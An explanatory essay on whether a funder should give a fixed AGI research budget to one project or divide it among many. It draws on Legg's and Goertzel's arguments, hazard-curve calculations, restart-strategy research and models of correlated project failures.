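# Many AGI projects or one: how dividing a research budget affects the chance of reaching human-level AI

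## The question and the people who have argued about it

A funder with a fixed sum to spend on reaching human-level AI by a certain date can give it all to one laboratory or divide it among many independent ones. Researchers have argued about that choice since at least 2009, when a few million dollars a year would have paid for one of the field's larger teams. The question is which option makes success by the deadline more likely, not whether anyone should want human-level AI sooner. A person can believe that many projects would get there faster and see that as a reason not to fund them.

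Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. But Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, use "AGI" for AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, even if not very well, and "human-level" for AI with intelligence comparable to a person's. A project is an organisation with its own budget, management and research decisions; "laboratory" and "team" mean the same thing. An approach is a technical route to the goal, such as simulating a brain in detail or training a large neural network on text. Compute is the computing power used to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. A fixed budget stays the same however many projects share it, so ten equal projects get a tenth each.

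People who argue about how to divide a research budget often confuse the number of projects with the number of approaches. One laboratory can pursue five approaches in five departments, while ten laboratories can all train much the same kind of network on much the same data. In the second case, the funder supports ten management teams but close to one approach, and if that approach can't reach human-level AI, all ten laboratories fail. Dividing money among organisations gives some protection against a bad manager or a stubborn founder, but it protects against a wrong idea only if the organisations try different ideas.

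How much that protection matters depends partly on whether present methods are enough. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Optimists can point to the speed of progress, while doubters can answer that a computer can check whether a program works but open-ended research has no such test. If present methods are enough, the remaining work may be mostly scaling them up, which favours concentrating the budget. If a new idea is still needed, dividing the budget has more appeal because nobody knows which team will have it.

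### Legg and the Singularity Institute

Shane Legg made the case for many teams in a 2009 blog post, a year before he co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. He was responding to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that wanted to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Legg's impression, as an outsider, was that the institute thought building AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system could produce something safe. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and expected "almost certain failure".

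Legg instead proposed "a kind of AGI VC company". A venture-capital (VC) firm buys stakes in many young companies, knowing that most will fail. Similarly, Legg's proposed parent organisation would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and take on new teams with new ideas. General safety work would continue in the background until a team started to make serious progress. The priority would then be to make that team's design as safe as possible.

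The remark about the horse contains two complaints. The first is that a single design may be wrong, so backing only one is risky. The second is that demanding a proof of correctness is risky because it rules out many designs that might work. Only the first bears on how many projects to fund, since the demand for proof would rule out just as many designs if a hundred teams had to meet it.

The institute's own writings suggest that it held only part of the view Legg attributed to it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) say the institute's main aim is to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself. They hope for strong guarantees about what such a system is trying to do, but say that nobody can guarantee how its actions will turn out. They don't say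 that only one central effort could be safe, and they wanted to seed several lines of research, from Friendly AI theory and brain emulation to methods of international cooperation, because the institute was "too small to carry out all the needed research".

In conversation, the institute's staff came closer to Legg's version. According to interview notes by Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, they described their mission as ensuring that Friendly AI came before the unfriendly kind. They therefore thought that publishing generally useful knowledge about how to build AGI could be dangerous. They were also laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project that might one day cost several million dollars a year, when the institute's total spending was about $500,000. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, said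 he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project decades later with results that would make its AI safe, but added that the work didn't necessarily have to happen in "MIRI's basement".

People who followed the institute still disagree about how central building Friendly AI itself was to its plans. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay from late 2025, treats this as the institute's plan around 2013. One commenter, who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers, remembered the plan as making technical progress on safety, building up a public research field, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. The institute also helped fund an outside project in 2008, when it and the company Novamente put up seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Novamente's Ben Goertzel recalls this in *The Singularity Institute's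 Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

Legg's phrase "only a centrally coordinated design effort" overstates what the institute published, though he was right that it wanted a narrow class of designs. The institute's reasons were also about safety, and predicting that its plan would fail doesn't refute them. Someone who expects the other routes to end in catastrophe may still prefer a plan that is unlikely to produce AGI.

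### Goertzel's price for one team

Like Legg, Goertzel was impatient with the demand for proof that an AGI would be safe. He doubted that anyone could produce one without using an impractical amount of computation, and he wanted to build early systems and study them. But he approached funding differently from Legg, because he thought he already had the right design. That design, CogPrime, went back to about 1996, and he estimated that OpenCog and earlier work had implemented perhaps 40% of it. In 2010 he worked out what it would take to build the rest.

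Goertzel's minimal team for reasonably fast progress had about 10 AI developers, 5 programmers to make the software run efficiently across many machines, 5 people for robotics and 5 for virtual worlds. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation brought it to 30. Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager made 33. Salaries and overheads averaged $130,000 per person, or $4.3 million a year, and hardware and an office brought the annual budget to about $5 million. The five-year total was $25 million, or $10 million to $13 million outside the United States.

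Goertzel, who was seeking the funding, estimated that $25 million would pay for an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly to a request such as building something surprising out of blocks. He guessed this would take five years, but said it could take three, or seven or eight. He thought much more capable systems might not take a great deal longer after that, but the $25 million didn't cover them.

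Still, the costing is a serious argument against dividing a budget. If $25 million were split evenly among five teams, each could pay for six or seven people for five years, or for Goertzel's full team for one year. If he was right about the minimum, the funder would get five projects that all moved "slowly and erratically", as he said his own did without the money.

The argument depends on a premise about the design as well as one about the size of the team. Goertzel was quite confident in CogPrime, though he admitted he might be wrong. A funder who shared his confidence had little reason to pay for rival projects, but one who saw CogPrime as one of several long shots needed more than its price to compare it with the others. Goertzel also hoped that a striking demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", would bring in money for OpenCog and many other AGI projects in parallel. That would increase the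 total budget, but it doesn't settle how to divide a fixed one.

### What other researchers thought in 2009

Other people in the field tended to agree with Legg. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI, most of them active AI researchers, and asked how funding of $100 billion a year would change their forecasts (because of a typo, some considered $1 billion instead). Most didn't expect the money to help much. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Some feared that massive funding would turn scholars into administrators or help a field suppress dissent.

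Several experts recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups with different approaches rather than funding a "Manhattan Project" on one approach. In the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) likewise report scepticism about massive funding, especially if a few approaches get most of it.

I would be a mistake to lean on this very hard.

The choice the respondents described changes the total sum, the number of groups and the number of approaches all at once, so we can't tell which of the three they cared about. They also agreed strongly that combining a wide range of approaches is better than relying on one, but a single team can do that, as Goertzel's intended to. Goertzel and colleagues take the doubts about massive funding as sincere because the respondents would have gained from it. But researchers in small groups also stand to gain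 from modest grants spread widely, so their preference for spreading the money deserves less weight. The doubts about large sums also look less convincing now that the strongest models of 2026 come from laboratories that spend billions of dollars on compute.

The respondents also disagreed about which milestone AI would reach first: passing as human in conversation, solving problems like a third-grade pupil, or doing Nobel-quality science. This is a problem for Legg's plan, because the parent organisation has to be able to recognise progress in order to drop the teams that aren't making any.

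### How many projects there were, and how big

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched publications, websites and company databases and found 72 AGI projects active in 2020, with a presence in 37 countries. They sorted the projects by size, based mainly on full-time staff but also on signs such as funding and publications, and found that most were very small.

| Size class | Full-time staff, roughly | Projects in 2020 |
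|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain simulation projects in Switzerland, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest, some of which were one person's hobby. Goertzel's team of 33 would have counted as medium-large, so by his standard 66 of the 72 projects were probably too small to make reasonably fast progress. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that a few projects may account for a large part of the field's progress, though they didn't try to measure this, and they warn that size is only a rough guide to what a project can do.

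Some of the 72 projects were connected. Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. Another researcher had started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy. About half of the 72 published at least some of their code. The count also excludes groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Researchers already disagreed in 2020 about whether deep learning could produce AGI without other kinds of algorithm.

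### What the answer depends on

The current debate over a single national or international AGI project is mostly about safety and power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), for instance, covers racing, concentration of power and the theft of AI models, with one line on the possible loss of innovation. Hardly anyone has worked through the narrower question of whether one project or many would be more likely to reach human-level AI.

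Legg and Goertzel could each be right on that question, under different assumptions. Much depends on how a project's chance of success grows with its funding. Spreading the budget makes sense if the first few million dollars provide most of that chance, but not if a team achieves almost nothing with less than $25 million. Spreading also helps only to the extent that projects fail for different reasons. Separate teams may waste money by repeating each other's work, or save it by reading each other's papers and hiring each other's staff. A single laboratory might run several approaches itself, if its managers are willing to keep funding alternatives to the one they favour. The funder might commit everything on the first day, or hold most of it back until some teams have results, which would require someone good at judging them. The budget may not be fixed either, since one flagship project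 might attract money that ten small ones would not, or the other way round.

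## The basic calculation: when dividing the money raises the chance

Legg and Goertzel made different guesses about how a project's chance of success grows with its funding. A funder can use such a guess to estimate how many projects to fund. The guess is a success curve, F(x), which gives the probability that a project with funding x reaches human-level AI by the deadline. The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that all projects have the same curve, learn nothing from each other, and are independent, meaning that one project's failure is no evidence that another will fail. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because projects often fail for a shared reason. Nobody knows the real curve, so the percentages below are illustrations.

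The funder needs only one project to succeed. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that making the same discovery a second or third time adds no value, and that society doesn't care who makes it first.

Suppose the funder splits a budget B equally among n projects. Each gets B/n and fails with probability 1 − F(B/n). Because the projects are independent, the chance that they all fail is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

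P = 1 − (1 − F(B/n))^n

Five projects with a 20% chance each, for example, give a 67% chance of at least one success. This is less than the 100% you get by adding their chances because sometimes two or more projects succeed, and the extra successes are wasted.

Economists have long used this formula for research, though often without a fixed budget. In Scherer (2011), *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, every approach costs the same and has the same chance of success, so a funder who adds an approach also spends more. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance, and it takes 60 projects to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. Scherer finds that it is worth supporting more approaches when each one's chance is low. But this doesn't carry over directly to a fixed budget, where every new project takes money from the others and so lowers their chances. Whether adding a project helps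 then depends on how much a project's chance falls when its funding is cut.

### A measure that adds up

Cumulative hazard is easier to work with here than probability because it adds up across independent projects. A project with a chance of success F(x) has a cumulative hazard of H(x) = −ln(1 − F(x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance is a hazard of 0.69, so two independent projects with that chance have a total hazard of 1.39, which converts back to a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. Hazard and probability are almost equal for small chances (a 10% chance is a hazard of 0.11) but very different for large ones. A 90% chance is a hazard of 2.3 and a 99% chance is 4.6, so raising one project from 90% to 99% adds as much hazard as a second independent project with a 90% chance.

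With n equal projects, the total hazard is n × H(B/n), and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−n × H(B/n)). Dividing the money therefore raises the chance exactly when

n × H(B/n) > H(B).

Dividing the money is not always better when projects have diminishing returns, if "returns" means probability of success. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of success with half the budget and a 90% chance with all of it. Returns are diminishing, because the first half of the budget adds 60 percentage points and the second half adds only 30. But if two projects get half the budget each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, which is less than the single project's 90%. If a project's chances were instead 6% with half the budget and 9% with all of it, two projects would have about a 12% chance between them, and dividing the money would be better.

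If two projects each have a good chance of success, they will often both succeed, and the second success is redundant. This rarely happens when both are long shots. A funder who thinks a well-funded laboratory is very likely to succeed therefore needs much stronger diminishing returns to justify funding a second one than a funder who thinks every laboratory will probably fail.

### Three shapes for the curve

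This example compares three possible hazard curves for a budget of 100 arbitrary units. Under all three, a single project with the whole budget has a hazard of 1, which means a 63% chance of reaching human-level AI.

On the first curve, H = x/100, so hazard is proportional to money. Ten projects with 10 each have a hazard of 0.1, which adds up to 1, the same as one project with 100. The chance is 63% however the funder divides the money.

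On the second curve, H = 0.1 × √x, so a project needs four times the money to double its hazard. A project with 10 has a hazard of 0.32, or a 27% chance of success, and ten of them have a total hazard of 3.2. The chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, compared with 63% for a single project with all 100. A curve like this would suit Legg's plan, because the first small sum a project receives adds more to its hazard than the same amount added later.

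The third curve is H = (x/100)². Doubling a project's money quadruples its hazard, which might happen if the parts of a system are of little use until they all work together. A project with 10 has a 1% chance of success, and ten such projects together have less than a 10% chance, so the funder should give all the money to one project.

Equal shares aren't always the best way to divide a budget, even among identical projects. *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline* (Lorenz, 2016) reports a condition that Van Moorsel and Wolter derived for a closely related problem. The chance of success is at a local maximum or minimum when the hazard rate, the slope of H, is the same for every share. Equal shares always meet that condition, but the funder still has to check whether they give a maximum or a minimum. They are the best way to divide the budget among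 a given number of projects on the square-root curve, but the worst on the squared curve, where two equal shares give a 39% chance of success, a 90/10 split gives 56%, and funding a single project gives 63%.

Taken literally, the square-root curve implies that the total hazard keeps growing as the funder divides the budget among more projects. With a hundred projects on a budget of 1 each, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and a million projects with a tiny fraction of that budget each would do better still. No real research programme works like that, because at some point a project's share won't pay for a single researcher.

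### Adding a minimum cost

A more believable curve has a minimum cost below which a project has no chance. Let H = 0.1 × √(x − 20) for projects that receive more than 20, and zero for the rest. The table shows the chance of at least one success on all four curves, still with a budget of 100.

| Equal projects | H = x/100 | H = 0.1√x | H = (x/100)² | H = 0.1√(x − 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 59% |
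| 2 | 63% | 76% | 39% | 67% |
| 3 | 63% | 82% | 28% | 67% |
| 4 | 63% | 86% | 22% | 59% |
| 5 | 63% | 89% | 18% | 0% |
| 10 | 63% | 96% | 10% | 0% |

With the minimum cost, two or three projects give the best chance of success, 67%. Four do no better than one because starting them uses so much of the budget. Five have no chance because each gets exactly 20, which covers only the cost of starting.

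The best number follows from the most efficient project size, the funding per project that buys the most hazard per unit of money. This is the size at which H(x)/x is highest, and it satisfies the condition

H′(x) = H(x)/x,

where H′(x) is the hazard that one more unit of money would add. In words, the next unit adds exactly as much as the average unit has added so far. In a smaller project the next unit would add more than the average, so the project should grow. In a larger one it would add less, and the money would do more good in another project of the efficient size. For the curve with the minimum cost, the condition gives x = 2 × (x − 20), so the most efficient size is 40.

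The ideal number of projects is the budget divided by that size, here 100/40 = 2.5. The funder can't start half a project, so they have to compare two projects with three, which in this case give the same chance of success. Two projects of 40 would leave 20 over, which is too little to give a third project any chance, so it should go to the other two.

The best number of projects grows with the budget. With a budget of 200, five projects are best, with an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 74% for a single project with all the money. With a budget of 400, ten projects are best, and the chance is 99%, compared with 86% for a single project. The most efficient project size stays at 40 as the budget grows, so a richer funder should mostly add projects rather than enlarge existing ones.

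A higher minimum cost has the opposite effect. If the minimum rises from 20 to 40 and the budget stays at 100, the most efficient size rises to 80. One project has a 54% chance, and two together have a 47% chance. On this curve, a second project is worth starting only if the budget is more than three times the minimum, and a third only if it is more than five times.

Goertzel's argument for a single team relied on a minimum of this kind. If the minimum were his $25 million and the curve had this shape, a funder would need more than $75 million before a second team was worth paying for, which was far more than anyone was offering in 2010. Both the $25 million minimum and the shape of the curve are open to doubt.

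The result also depends on how hazard rises with funding above the minimum. Suppose that hazard is proportional to a project's funding beyond the first 20, so that H = (x − 20)/100. Each extra project then costs another 20 in start-up money with no offsetting gain. One project has a 55% chance and two have 45%, and one project has the better chance however large the budget is. To justify funding more than one, a funder has to believe that large projects run into diminishing returns.

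### Loury's research race

Economists reached the same curve by studying competition between firms. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each invest a sum at the start and then wait for a discovery that arrives at a random date. The first firm to make it takes the prize. A firm that invests x has a constant chance per unit of time, h(x), of making the discovery, and because the firms are independent, their rates add up. By a deadline T, a firm's cumulative hazard is h(x) × T, so for any deadline, Loury's h has the same shape as H.

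Loury assumed that h may have increasing returns up to some level of investment and has diminishing returns after it. He also identified the most efficient project size, which is the level of investment where h(x)/x is highest. The example curve with a minimum cost is an extreme case of this S-shape, because the first 20 brings no return.

Loury's conclusions depend on who chooses the number of firms. If firms can enter freely, they do so until none expects a profit. If returns to spending increase at first, each firm ends up smaller than the most efficient size, so a funder with the same total sum could get a higher chance of success per unit of time by paying for fewer, larger projects. Loury also found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society because it ignores that its own success makes its rivals' spending worthless. So a crowded field of private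 laboratories isn't evidence that funding many laboratories is the best use of the money.

Loury also finds that as more firms compete, each invests less, but the first discovery is still expected sooner. This doesn't show that a funder should divide a fixed budget among more projects, because total spending in the race isn't fixed. New firms bring their own money, while a funder with a set budget has to take it from existing projects.

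Dasgupta and Maskin argue that parallel research needn't be wasteful unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification, in which case society should pursue only one project. They also call the assumption of independent risks, which Loury and others made, "unsatisfactory".

### Many short runs or one long one

Computer scientists can test a version of the funder's choice, with processor time in place of money. Some algorithms make random choices as they search for a solution. They always give a correct answer when they finish, but the time they take varies between runs on the same problem. A programmer with 100 hours of processor time can use it for one run of up to 100 hours or for ten separate runs of up to 10 hours each.

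Lorenz also gives the same formula for the chance that at least one of several equal runs succeeds before a deadline. The chance doesn't depend on whether ten runs happen at once on ten processors or one after another on a single processor with ten times as long. Running them at once finishes sooner, but for a given amount of processor time, only dividing the work into separate attempts changes the chance of success.

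Experiments on real computers suggest that the model works well when the runs are independent. In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) measured how long single runs of a search algorithm took on three classical puzzles. From these times they predicted how much faster the first solution would arrive if many copies ran at once, and tested the predictions on up to 256 processor cores. The predictions matched the measured speed-ups very well up to 100 cores and were about 20% off at 256.

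They also show that a minimum running time limits how much faster extra copies can make a search. In one of their worked examples, every run needs at least 100 steps, and then another 1,000 on average, so a single run takes an average of 1,100. With ten copies, the first to finish takes about 200 steps, which is 5.5 times faster, but the ten use 2,000 steps between them. No number of copies could make the search more than 11 times faster, because every copy has to get through the same first 100 steps. Running ten copies may suit a programmer with idle processors, but a funder who has to pay for every step would do better with one run.

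Short runs save work when a program that has been running for hours is probably stuck, but not when it is probably close to finishing. Long runs are often stuck when running times are heavy-tailed, which means that extremely long runs are much more frequent than they would be if the chance of finishing stayed constant from minute to minute. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that, for any distribution of running times, the best policy is always to restart after the same fixed time, which may be infinite, meaning that the programmer should never restart.

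Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, sorts common distributions by whether some restart time would lower the average runtime. Restarts help with the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. They make no difference with the exponential, in which the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes, just as dividing the budget made no difference when hazard was proportional to money. They do harm with the uniform distribution, in which every finishing time up to some limit is equally likely. The funder's equivalent is a project whose chance of success rises in a straight line with its budget, reaching certainty at 100. One project with the full 100 then succeeds for sure, while ten projects with 10 each have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

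Lorenz also gives a simple sufficient test. If the median running time is less than half the average, restarts help, because a few very long runs must be pulling the average up. Heavy tails aren't an exact guide, since restarts don't help with some heavy-tailed distributions and do help with some lighter-tailed ones. For the log-normal distribution, which fits the running times of many search algorithms, some restart time always lowers the average, but only slightly unless running times are widely spread.

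### New, used and unlucky

The rule for dividing a budget also appears in reliability theory, which studies how long equipment lasts. *Functional inequalities for modified Bessel functions* (2010) explains that a component is "new better than used" if a new one is more likely to survive the next thousand hours than an old one. In research, money takes the place of hours, and success takes the place of breakdown. The property then means that a project that has already spent money without success is at least as likely to succeed with the next million as a new project. If that holds at every level of spending, one project always has at least as good a chance as several. With the reverse property, "new worse than used", a new project has the better chance with the next million, and dividing the budget never lowers the chance of success.

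The names are confusing here because a long wait is good when waiting for a machine to break down but bad when waiting for a project to succeed.

A stricter property is an increasing failure rate, which *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a chance of failing in the next fixed interval that never falls as the item gets older. The squared curve has this property, and it always favours a single project. But the paper also gives an example in which two distributions have an increasing failure rate and their average does not. This matters to a funder who can't tell good approaches from bad ones, because the funder's forecast has to average over both.

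Suppose that each project's hazard grows with the square of its funding, H = (x/50)². If every approach is sound, one project with the whole budget of 100 has a 98% chance of success, and two projects with 50 each have a combined chance of 86%. Now suppose that each project's approach has an independent 50% chance of being a dead end that no amount of money would fix. The single project's chance drops to 49%, while the two projects have a combined chance of 53%. Two projects now do better, even though the returns to money within a sound project haven't changed, because a single project can never have more than a 50% chance and a second might succeed if the first is a dead end. Ten projects would still be far too many, with a combined chance of 18%.

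A funder can also be misled by looking only at small changes in the number of projects. *First Passage Time in Geometric Resetting of First-Order Methods in Linear Programming* (Koubaa and Mareček, 2026) studies algorithms that restart at random, with the same probability at every step. It proves that restarts can't reduce the average time if the expected time left in an unfinished run is never longer than the expected time for a fresh one, and can't increase it if the time left is never shorter. Many processes fit neither description. In one of the paper's examples, a run takes either 1 step or 101, with equal probability, so the average is 51. Occasional restarts raise the average because they interrupt long runs that have already made progress. Restarting after almost every step lowers it to about 2, because the algorithm soon gets a 1-step run.

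The same thing can happen with projects. Suppose a project has an 18% chance of success with a tenth of the budget, 33% with half and 63% with all of it, because there is a cheap trick that might work and an expensive method that is more dependable. Dividing the budget between two projects lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 55%, but dividing it among ten raises it to 86%.

Programmers can avoid such errors by running an algorithm a thousand times and measuring how long it takes, but nobody can do that with attempts to build human-level AI. For programmers who can't measure running times in advance, Luby and colleagues designed a schedule of runs whose length slowly increases. Lorenz reports that its average running time is longer than that of the best possible schedule by at most a logarithmic factor. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts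 to the algorithms that plan a robot's movements, notes that no schedule can give a better worst-case guarantee if the distribution of running times is unknown. The nearest equivalent for a funder would be a mixture of many small projects and a few large ones. But the guarantee is about average running time and assumes unlimited restarts, while a funder with a fixed budget may run out of money before the large projects begin.

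## Whether projects fail for the same reasons

Two funders can agree about the success curve and still be right to divide their money differently, because the curve doesn't show why a project might fail. Another project might avoid a cause of failure that is specific to the first, but extra projects give little protection against a cause they all share.

Suppose that human-level AI has a fixed but unknown cost. A project succeeds if it has at least that much money and fails otherwise. The funder thinks the cost is between 1 and 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the cost is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. A project with 1,000 to spend covers three of those four ranges, so it has a 75% chance of success. A project with 100 has a 50% chance.

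The funder has 1,000 and could give it all to one project or give 100 to each of ten. If the unknown cost depends only on the problem, it is the same for all ten projects, so they all succeed if it is below 100 and all fail if it is above. Dividing the money then cuts the chance of success from 75% to 50%. But if each approach has its own cost, independent of the others, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 99.9%. The success curve is the same in both cases, but adding up the hazards gives the right answer only when the costs are independent.

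| Equal projects | One cost shared by all | Separate costs | Even odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 63% | 95% | 79% |
| 5 | 58% | 99% | 78% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 75% |

A funder who has no idea whether the cost is shared can use the last column. Three projects do best, because they lose only 12 percentage points if the cost is shared and gain 20 if the costs are separate. Ten projects do no better than one.

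Splitting the budget also helps less if projects share the same dead ends. In the earlier example where hazard grew with the square of funding, two projects were more likely to succeed than one (53% against 49%) because each had its own 50% chance of being on a hopeless path. If both follow the same path, their chance of success falls to 43%, and one project is the better choice at 49%.

### Ten long shots

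If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that none of them can work, perhaps because the problem is much harder than anyone thinks, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 45%. Adding ten more projects like these would raise it to only 49%, and no number of them could raise it above 50%.

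The possibility that nothing works halves the chance of success however the funder divides the money, so the funder can set it aside and compare the options on the assumption that the problem is solvable. This can change which option is better. Suppose that one project with the whole budget has a 48% chance of success, which is worse than the 65% from ten independent projects. With the shared doubt, the single project must have a 96% chance if the problem is solvable, while the ten projects have 89% between them, so the funder should back the single project.

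Projects' results can also be negatively correlated, as Dasgupta and Maskin mention in a footnote. In basic research there is sometimes only one right way to do something, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. Each approach that fails then makes the others more likely to be right. If exactly one of ten approaches is right, and each project has enough money to succeed if its approach is right, funding all ten makes success certain.

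| How ten projects with a 10% chance each are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of the ten approaches is right | 100% |
| Independent | 65% |
| Even chance that none can work, otherwise 20% each | 45% |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% |

The average number of successes is one in every row. The rows differ only in how much the successes bunch together.

### When failure counts against everyone

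The history of AI research may not show that projects have diminishing returns, even if each extra year of effort seems less likely than the last to produce AGI. A forecasting method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, helps explain why. Davidson tried to estimate when AGI would arrive from very little information. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In the simplest version of the method, he treated each year of research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't.

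Davidson assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, but that nobody knows what p is. A forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. After n failures, the expected chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v),

where 1/N is the guess before the first trial and v sets how quickly failures change it (a larger v means a slower change). If the first guess is 1/100 and v is 1, then 100 failures reduce the estimate to 1/200. Davidson's central guess for the first year was 1/300, so 64 failures would have reduced it to 1/364.

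The estimate falls in a way that looks like diminishing returns. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the forecast, gives the chance of success over longer periods. With a first guess of 1/100, the chance is 33% for the first 50 years and 50% for the first 100, so the second 50 years add only half as much as the first. If the funder can buy 100 trials and reads these figures as a success curve, two projects with 50 trials each would seem to give about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 50% for one project with all 100.

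But research in this model is equally productive throughout, since the true chance of success per trial, p, stays the same. Only the forecaster's estimate of p falls, because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. If the difficulty comes from the task, a second project faces it too, so 50 trials by each of two teams give the same 50% chance of success as 100 trials by one team. The 55% figure is correct only if each team's approach has its own p, so that one team's failures are no evidence about the other's chances.

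Uncertainty about the task makes dividing the budget pointless here, because Davidson's trials count equally whichever project runs them. It made division harmful in the example of the unknown cost, because each project had to pay the whole cost by itself.

Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. A forecaster who gave this a 20% chance in 1956, and otherwise used his central guess, should have raised that probability to 23% by 2020. One who instead expected a 10% chance of success in the first year should have raised it to 67%. So a failure should make people doubt that anyone can solve the problem, especially if they were confident it was easy.

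In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were. Funders now have far better evidence about how close researchers are, but they still have to decide whether disappointing results should make them less optimistic about one team, its approach, or every project.

### Why competitors choose similar projects

A funder who pays for several competing laboratories may get less variety than it would expect from their number. Dasgupta and Maskin model two firms, each of which picks a research project from a line running from 0 to 1. The closer two projects are on the line, the more they tend to succeed or fail together. Projects cost least at the middle of the line and more towards the ends, so a firm pays more for an unusual project. Society gets the value of the better result, and only the firm that produced it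 earns anything.

They prove that, under these assumptions, the firms choose projects that are too similar. When a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, at least one of them is more likely to succeed, because the rival may then succeed where the firm fails. That is good for society, but the firm earns nothing from its rival's success, so it has too little reason to choose a different project.

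Suppose two firms are pursuing the same approach, which has a 40% chance of working, and will either both succeed or both fail. The prize is worth $2 billion, and they split it if both succeed, so each firm's expected winnings are $400 million. One of them could switch to an independent approach with a 20% chance of working. This would raise the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 40% to 52%. But the switching firm's own expected winnings would drop to $320 million, so it doesn't switch.

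The firm would profit from switching if the other approach had more than a 25% chance of success, so competition leaves some variety but eliminates some of the long shots that a funder who wanted a single success would pay for. Dasgupta and Maskin reach the same result in a version where each project simply succeeds or fails, and that version doesn't require the winner to capture the full social benefit. They call their conclusion tentative. Their model has only two firms, and for some versions of the cost curve they show only that making the projects slightly less similar would help, not which arrangement is best overall.

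They also find that firms whose projects are independent may take more risk than is best for society, because a firm that needs to beat its rival benefits from an occasional exceptional result. Competition can therefore produce projects that are both risky and similar.

A funder who owned both firms in the example would tell one of them to switch to the 20% approach. Legg's parent organisation could do this, since it would choose its teams and gain from any team's success. A funder who gave grants to the laboratories with the best individual prospects would tend to back the same approach twice, because the 40% approach would look better than the 20% one for each grant.

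### A portfolio of vaccines

In 2020, economists had to estimate how likely COVID-19 vaccine candidates were to fail for the same reasons, because governments were deciding which vaccines to pay for before anyone knew which would work. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) modelled how many candidates a country should support by paying for factories while clinical trials were still running.

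In their model, a vaccine candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. They gave a 90% chance that a vaccine against the virus was feasible at all. The platform, or general type of vaccine, had an 80% chance of working for established types such as inactivated virus, 60% for RNA vaccines, which nobody had yet approved for human use, and 40% for DNA vaccines. Each subcategory within a platform had an 80% chance of being free of problems of its own. The individual candidate's chance rose from 14% before human trials to 50% in the last phase. An inactivated-virus vaccine in the last phase therefore had an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 29%.

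Vaccine candidates share only some of these levels. Two RNA vaccines both fail if the RNA platform fails. An RNA vaccine and an inactivated-virus vaccine share only the first level.

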